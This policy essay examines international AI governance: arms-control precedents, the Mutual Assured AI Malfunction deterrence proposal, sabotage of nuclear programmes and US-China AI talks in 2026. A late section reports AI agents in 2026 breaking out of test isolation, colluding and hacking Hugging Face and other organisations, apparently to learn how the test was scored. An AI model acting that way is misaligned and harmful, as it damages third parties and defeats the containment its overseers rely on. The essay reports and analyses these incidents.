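Many sceptics would divide AI governance among several institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and none in overall charge. Governments would mostly widen the mandates of existing organisations and create new ones only for tasks that those organisations could not do. AI Frontiers names the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union as models, because they coordinate the safe use of technologies that are already widespread. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that one agency could deal effectively with problems that vary so much between fields.

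Backovsky and Bryson give a discouraging account of how dividing AI governance among separate bodies has worked so far. The Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members in 2023, could not work on national defence under its terms of reference. For at least the partnership's first three years, its steering committee also treated AI governance as outside its remit. The IAEA, by contrast, combines technical and political work and is independent enough to contradict its most powerful member, as its director general did in 2003 over American claims about Iraqi weapons. Separate bodies may be better for problems such as medical AI or bank lending, where expertise differs by sector. They seem much less suitable for stopping one dangerous kind of training, which could continue wherever none of their mandates applied.

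In 2022 Scharre and Megan Lamberth proposed narrow limits. In Hatz's summary, states would restrict specific military capabilities that both sides want to limit and can check. Klyman and Piliero would restrict behaviour instead. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and suggest a similar promise on the use of AI in influence operations. They also draw on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which regulates how American and Soviet ships behave near each other. New technology does not make the agreement obsolete, because it limits manoeuvres and not equipment. They would adapt its rule on advance notice to large training runs.

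Notice of this kind is a confidence-building measure, and Lonergan also thinks such measures have better prospects than arms control. They would require much less inspection but would leave each country free to train whatever it liked.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, thinks even the hotline agreed in September follows the wrong model. A few states hold nuclear arsenals, in known places and under a chain of command, whereas AI spreads through the market. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for infectious disease. Such a system suits harms that build up across many users, and it could begin without any limit on AI development. But disease surveillance usually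 detects an outbreak after it has started, which would be too late if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence.

### Reasoning from few cases

Supporters and sceptics both rely on a few precedents. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and had no military substitute for. If he is right, the outlook for an AI treaty is poor, but there are few cases against which to test his claim.

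If rivals had attempted such a limit three times and failed each time, the usual statistical standard would not rule out a success rate as high as 63 percent per attempt. At that rate, three failures in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). After eight straight failures, the highest rate not ruled out would be 31 percent. These figures assume that the attempts were independent, but many of the real ones involved the same two superpowers, so the evidence is weaker still.

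The choice of cases can bias conclusions about arms control as a model for AI. Famous treaties are mostly ones that governments signed, and governments sign more readily when a limit requires them to give up little. Proposals that diplomats dropped early are seldom included. A reader who begins with the NPT and the Montreal Protocol will expect more from an AI treaty than one who begins with the Baruch Plan. McNamara says the debate about AI and arms control is selective in another way, often starting from arms races and neglecting concepts such as strategic stability and reciprocal risk reduction.

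History also offers no direct counterfactuals, as Ord points out in Hatz's review, so nobody can test how much the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and supporters give the treaty some of the credit. Backovsky and Bryson mention the rival explanation that American efforts to contain the technology did more than cooperative governance. Robichaud, who thinks the controls have worked, says luck also helped to prevent nuclear war.

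People may also choose an analogy because it supports what they already want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology firms have used the idea of a race with China to argue for looser regulation and closer ties with the military. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. People have also used nuclear history to argue for opposing policies. OpenAI's leaders invoked the IAEA in 2023 to support international oversight, and Sacks invoked the Cold War in 2026 to oppose a deal.

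A more careful way to use precedent is to identify what made a treaty possible and then check whether the same condition holds for AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, do this with the NPT. As Hatz reports, they argue that the superpowers agreed to it only once each could do the other unacceptable harm and both saw that stopping the bomb's spread was in their interest. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability between them would mean.

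## The case for deterrence and denial instead of a treaty

Some strategists think a government can protect itself without first reaching a shared understanding with its rivals. It would keep its lead, deny them chips and other key inputs, and threaten to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive advantage. These strategists distrust treaties because dishonest governments break them, which leaves only the honest ones constrained. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme.

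Some who hold this view want to win the race. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after his summit with Xi in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out opening American AI to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Trump put the lead at a year or more, which is longer than most published measurements of it.

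Others want a stable stand-off in which neither side can win. For that, the American government should leave its data centres exposed, provided that its rival does the same. If it wants to win instead, it should protect them and hide the work done there. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes such a policy, which would also threaten massive retaliation for any attack.

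### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for a stand-off. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty without force behind it. They also reject an American bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment to keep the United States competitive.

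Hendrycks and colleagues expect states without superintelligence to disable a rival's project to build it before the project succeeds. The rival might otherwise use superintelligence to invent weapons that could disable a nuclear arsenal, or it could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

At first, intelligence agencies would monitor rival AI projects through spies, hacking and satellites. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A state that detected one would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If the project continued, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

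Each government is supposed to hold back because it expects to lose its investment if it doesn't. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep these data centres vulnerable, and would build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They compare the arrangement with the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences and so kept both superpowers open to retaliation. Strategists call it mutual vulnerability when each rival can do the other unacceptable harm.

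In the repeated game above, restraint lasts if δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5, where q is the chance that a secret breakout succeeds. MAIM is an attempt to lower q without a treaty. For a breakout to fail, the other side must detect it and stop it. Suppose it detects 80 percent of breakouts and stops 70 percent of those. Then 1 − q is 0.56, and a government with a δ of 0.9 holds back by a narrow margin, since 0.9 × 0.56 is 0.504. If detection falls to 70 percent, the product falls to 0.441 and the government races.

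### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, wanted enough nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. His department eventually took this to mean killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. The strategist Donald Brennan, who opposed the doctrine, added "mutual" to get the acronym. Once the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States, neither could gain from striking first.

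| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | An AI project that threatens rivals' survival |
| Response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage, then open attack |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main requirement | Enough weapons survive a first strike | The project stays visible and vulnerable |

MAD deterred attack through the threat of retaliation alone. It did not have to stop anyone from building a weapon, and the retaliatory strike did not have to save the country that launched it. MAIM has to make a project fail, or at least make failure likely enough that nobody starts one. Mazarr therefore says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first with impunity, whereas MAIM depends on both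 being ready to do so.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and liken MAIM to American pre-emption against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation, because a saboteur does not need to survive a first strike and the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if nobody can trace the culprit. But retaliation still matters, because the victim of sabotage may threaten it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

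### Objections and replies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as intolerable if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that recursive self-improvement might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. A government could set the red line earlier, at the ability to do AI research, but a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so it would be hard to forbid one ability while allowing the other.

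Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think vague red lines can still work. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. The comparison supports the use of vague red lines, but it doesn't address detection, because a country knows when its power grid has failed but may not know when a foreign laboratory has handed its research over to AI.

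In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM requires. Developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Even in a known data centre, spies would have to judge what a model could do, which its own developers often fail to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

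MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers could return to a copy saved before the attack or turn off the power before malicious software reached all their chips. MIRI reports that in war games such as "AI 2027", the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but did not stop it. The sample is small, and the players had to guess how well such attacks would work. Mazarr says that without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

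Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful too. A government that expects sabotage must divert money from research to defences, and they claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. MAIM only has to work for some years, until governments can move to a system they can verify. But delay helps less if both sides suffer it equally, or if developers use the time to protect themselves. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

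Acting on bad information is an even greater danger. In an earlier RAND essay, Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects for signs of a breakout. False alarms could be common. Suppose that a rival attempts a breakout in 5 percent of years, that spies notice 90 percent of real attempts, and that they raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

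Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had written a doctrine, and that a weak AI power such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it saw no other way to stop a rival. An agreed escalation ladder would at least let both sides start with small steps and talk before taking larger ones. This answer is reasonable if states already have that fear, but Mazarr thinks they mostly do not. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, with no single moment at which a state could gain total dominance, and he sees little sign that either government thinks otherwise.

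Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States harden and disperse its own and prepare society for AI-driven attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry resilient, without trying to win the race or restrict progress. These RAND proposals would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. They would be safer if AI advances gradually, but a hardened laboratory that began rapid recursive self-improvement would be very hard to stop.

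MIRI would keep deterrence but set the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Other states could detect these more easily, though the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. This version of deterrence is close to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows members to disrupt nonmembers' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead to agreements that states can verify and enforce. They disagree with treaty supporters partly about whether the threat or the agreement has to come first.

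### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. The reactor had not started operating, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. But Saddam Hussein's government then began a secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Dan Reiter wrote in 2005 that the nuclear programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 after the raid. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the work only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

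Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor say it kept Iraq from having a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have proceeded without the raid. Israel had a clearer success in Syria in 2007, when it destroyed an unfinished reactor that Syria is not known to have rebuilt.

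Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, was a covert alternative to bombing. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the vulnerable centrifuges. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration estimated the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though other experts doubted that the delay was so long. Security researchers exposed the worm in 2010. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later installed thousands more.

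Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes all of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except for one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Early estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to as much as two years, according to the Pentagon. The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further attacks on nuclear sites.

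These attacks also ended most inspection. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. In September Iran agreed to new inspection procedures, but in November it declared the agreement void. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

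Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can no longer rule out diversion. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

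The uninspected Isfahan plant shows how much outsiders no longer know about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, one day before inspectors were due to visit and the bombing began. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels, but the IAEA knows neither its exact location nor its condition, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Iran had already built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, so the strikes did not start its move underground, but they did remove the inspectors who could have established what was left.

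Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Iran bargain away its programme "have not thus far succeeded". Those efforts may still have caused severe damage and a long delay. For MAIM, the loss of inspection may matter as much as the delay, because a government that has attacked once needs good information to decide whether to attack again. Copies of a trained model would also be much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

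Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both could. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about helping. The Soviet Union was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

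## Can rivals agree while one of them is ahead?

In 1944, before anyone had the atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade the leaders of Britain and the United States to prevent a nuclear arms race. They turned him down, but within two years the United States offered the Soviet Union a plan along the lines he wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study that offer in *International Control of Powerful Technology* because it is a rare case in which one country alone had a powerful new weapon and influential people there seriously considered giving it up.

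### The offer of 1946

Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on the "international control of atomic energy". In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how inspection would work, in what order countries would act or what would happen to existing plants. In September Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians, although Soviet spies inside the project were already passing on information about it.

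In the same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They advised sharing the science and keeping the manufacturing and military details secret. By November 1945 Bush had worked out a plan in three stages. Scientists would first share basic research, then a United Nations agency would begin inspections while governments exchanged more practical knowledge, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a harder line until he found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. He adopted a modified version of Bush's plan in December, and Stalin agreed that month to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission.

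Byrnes then appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. It gave the detailed work to consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries could lawfully mine and enrich uranium, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. Oppenheimer's group wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to do all the dangerous work, so that any national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. States could still run power stations on fuel from the authority.

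In case the agreement broke down, the group also planned for the authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if governments seized the plants on their own soil. This would make joining safer for the weaker side. In Gan's model of an AI pause, though, such equality makes the agreement harder to sustain.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June 1946, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. As a first step, he asked for a survey of Soviet resources. He also left much of the mining and refining to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have wanted to look like the plan's author, protect the United States if Moscow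 cheated, and keep the nuclear industry in private hands.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The UN commission voted on Baruch's plan at the end of December 1946. Ten members approved it while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The commission kept meeting until July 1949 without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August that year.

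### Who would go first

Baruch's order of steps was a large part of the difficulty. The Soviet Union would have revealed its secret resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Washington could have taken the information and then stopped, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would instead have destroyed its only advantage before anyone had shown that inspection of the Soviet Union could work.

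A short calculation shows how much trust each order requires. Let V be the value to Moscow of a completed agreement, and let D be the harm if Moscow discloses everything and Washington then walks out. If Moscow thinks Washington will keep its word with probability p, disclosing first is worth

pV − (1 − p)D,

which is positive when p > D/(V + D). If V is 10 and D is 6, Moscow has to put the chance above 37.5 percent. Now suppose that Moscow discloses in six equal parts, and that Washington gives something up after each part before Moscow continues. Moscow then risks only 1 at a time, and the same formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. Washington can make the same calculation about dismantling its bombs.

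Small alternating steps let rivals begin cooperating with very little trust. They help less against a dishonest government that is patient enough to match every step but the last. Some concessions also can't be split into small steps. Handing over a list of a country's secret mines, or a copy of a trained AI model, gives most of the secret away at once. Governments could more easily declare data centres one at a time or switch off chips in batches.

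Baruch and Gromyko each proposed something close to a single large step that the other side would take first. Earlier American plans had been more flexible. The State Department's December 1945 version allowed governments to start a new stage before finishing the previous one.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The most important cause was probably Soviet determination to have a bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's changes can't have prompted it. Historians believe Moscow offered the Gromyko plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. But they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and cannot say how Stalin would have responded if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's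 advice in 1944.

The terms would also have locked in an American advantage. Even if everyone had kept their word, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would never have tested one. An AI agreement could favour either side, depending on what it limited. Beijing has reason to reject a freeze on chips, which would preserve the large American advantage in compute. Washington has reason to reject a common ceiling on training runs, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it would let the follower catch up with the leader and then hold both at that level.

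Baruch fought hardest over the veto, though it was probably worth little to either side. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rule. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since their draft gives both the United States and China a veto.

Secrecy also did damage by making the American lead hard to judge. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one the following month. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was much closer. A government that expects its monopoly to last for decades will demand large concessions for giving it up. The same mistake is possible now, because Trump claims a larger American lead in AI than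 most published measurements show.

Domestic politics left American negotiators little room to compromise. Senators protested in December 1945 that Secretary of State James Byrnes might give away atomic information before inspections were in place. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke two months later, and that summer Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. By then, Zaidi and Dafoe say, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda.

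They also warn that this is only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with calling the outcome "overdetermined", and there is too little evidence to choose between the two claims. Some conditions for agreement were better in 1946 than they are today. The rivals had just fought a war as allies, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. But the United States and the Soviet Union knew less about each other than the United States and China do now, and had fewer interests in common.

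### Cuba, the hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev spent nearly two weeks trying to end the crisis without a war, and slow communication made this harder. One long message from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It was a teleprinter, because both sides thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstanding. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to the ship's aid. The hotline let one side explain a movement that the other could see and might have misread,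 though it didn't limit any weapons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 did impose a limit. Negotiations to ban all nuclear tests had begun in 1958, amid public alarm about radioactive fallout. They stalled over underground explosions, which seismographs could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It reduced its demand from about 20 visits a year to seven, but Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded any more as spying.

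In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because each side could detect those with its own aircraft, satellites and other sensors, without entering the other's territory. The dispute over inspection remained unresolved, and both countries kept testing underground. A similar AI agreement might cover only data centres too large to hide.

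The United States was far ahead when it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. By common estimates, it had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told senators that the treaty would help prolong American superiority because the United States had more experience of testing underground. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, including the most powerful nuclear explosion ever. Each government could believe that the treaty preserved an advantage of its own. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests.

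### Does agreement need mutual vulnerability?

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each could do the other unacceptable harm. The contrast between 1946 and 1963 supports their argument, although other things also changed between those years. In 1946 the Soviet Union could not attack American cities, but in 1963 each country could destroy many of the other's.

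| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear balance | American monopoly | Large American lead, both sides vulnerable |
| Scope | All dangerous atomic work | Tests outside the ground |
| Checks | Survey and inspection inside the Soviet Union | Each side's own sensors |
| Order of steps | Moscow discloses, then Washington disarms | Both stop at the same time |
| Recent crisis | World war, fought as allies | Near-war between the two |

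Any of these differences might explain why one proposal failed and the other succeeded, but the timing offers some evidence. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb small enough for an aircraft in 1955 and a long-range missile in 1957. The two rivals were therefore already becoming vulnerable to each other when the test-ban talks began, yet the talks went on for five years without a treaty, so mutual vulnerability was clearly not sufficient. The decisive change in July 1963 was a narrower ban.

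Rivals may be able to agree on limits even while one of them is ahead. In 1922 the United States accepted limits on battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty, although it could have outbuilt its rivals, because Congress did not want to pay for the race. A leader can gain from a limit in several ways, including lower spending and safety from attack.

Vulnerability probably mattered in 1963 because it reduced the value of being ahead. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a plateau in the strategic value of nuclear weapons, and they see no obvious plateau for AI. If each improvement in AI brings military and economic gains, the leading country has a reason to refuse limits however vulnerable it is. The United States and China can already do each other unacceptable harm with nuclear weapons, and this has not produced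 limits on AI.

The risk of accidents could create a different kind of plateau. If more capable AI were also more likely to escape its developers' control, a larger lead might make the leader less safe. In the game described earlier, when the risk of catastrophe was high enough, a player did better under mutual restraint than by racing alone. A government needs a reason to believe this risk is real, and for many people the incidents of 2026 were the first evidence from outside a laboratory.

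### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and was one of the companies they hacked during a test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April. OpenAI later acknowledged other intrusions by its agents, including one into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

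These attacks harmed companies and embarrassed governments without bringing anyone close to war, but they showed how an accident between rivals might begin. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times. LaRoche considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

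A hotline would be most useful for warnings sent before the victim has noticed an intrusion. Suppose American officials think an intrusion by Chinese agents is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. A denial after they discover it would be almost no evidence either way, since Beijing would deny a deliberate attack too. But if Beijing would send an early warning after 80 percent of accidents and only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, receiving one would raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 89 percent.

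However, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government cannot warn a rival about an accident that its own companies have not discovered. An AI hotline would therefore need developers to monitor their agents closely and report accidents to their government immediately.

In November, technology failures disrupted American air travel, banking and national security systems. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that a nationwide halt to air travel affected more than 18,000 flights. Security experts linked the failures to companies rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools have made much easier to find. No rogue AI system was involved, and a senior intelligence official said that the outages were unrelated to one another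 and that no state had attacked.

The outages may have had more political effect than the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that the White House was criticized for the outages and for its response to AI tools that can carry out cyberattacks. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China in the same week. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because he had also just met Xi and his party had just lost the midterm elections.

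### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The prospect of such insight gives the country that is ahead a reason to talk even if it doesn't intend to accept limits, but it also gives the country that is behind a reason to say little, as Baruch's survey did. Officials held the first session shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

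During that visit the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council's, which calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts left out details that matter more than the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

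After the summit, Trump said that a leader does not "open it up", which limited how far all this could go. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The confidence that lets a leader discuss risks also makes it unwilling to accept limits.

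Some American hawks think that China supports controls because it is behind. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, argues that China would gain from a treaty by speeding up while everyone else slowed down, since the United States would enforce the treaty at home and the Communist Party would not. American officials could have said much the same about Gromyko's plan. The argument depends on China being able to cheat undetected. If inspectors could check both countries, a joint slowdown would not by itself help the country that is behind catch up.

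Four days after the September summit, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, the Associated Press and other outlets reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not bind Chinese companies or cap anyone's training runs. It might still make a later agreement easier, because a government needs reliable information about its own laboratories before it can promise anything about them.

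In November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the United States and China would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, in a speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

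In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The new understanding goes further and covers major military operations in general, but its status is weaker than Bessent's account suggests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese side did publicly confirm the general idea. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control".

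TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what a major operation is, how much a human would have to do or how anyone would monitor compliance. The narrower nuclear principle also still lacks agreed definitions and any means of holding anyone to account, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved", and a rival could not tell from outside whether the officer had thought about it.

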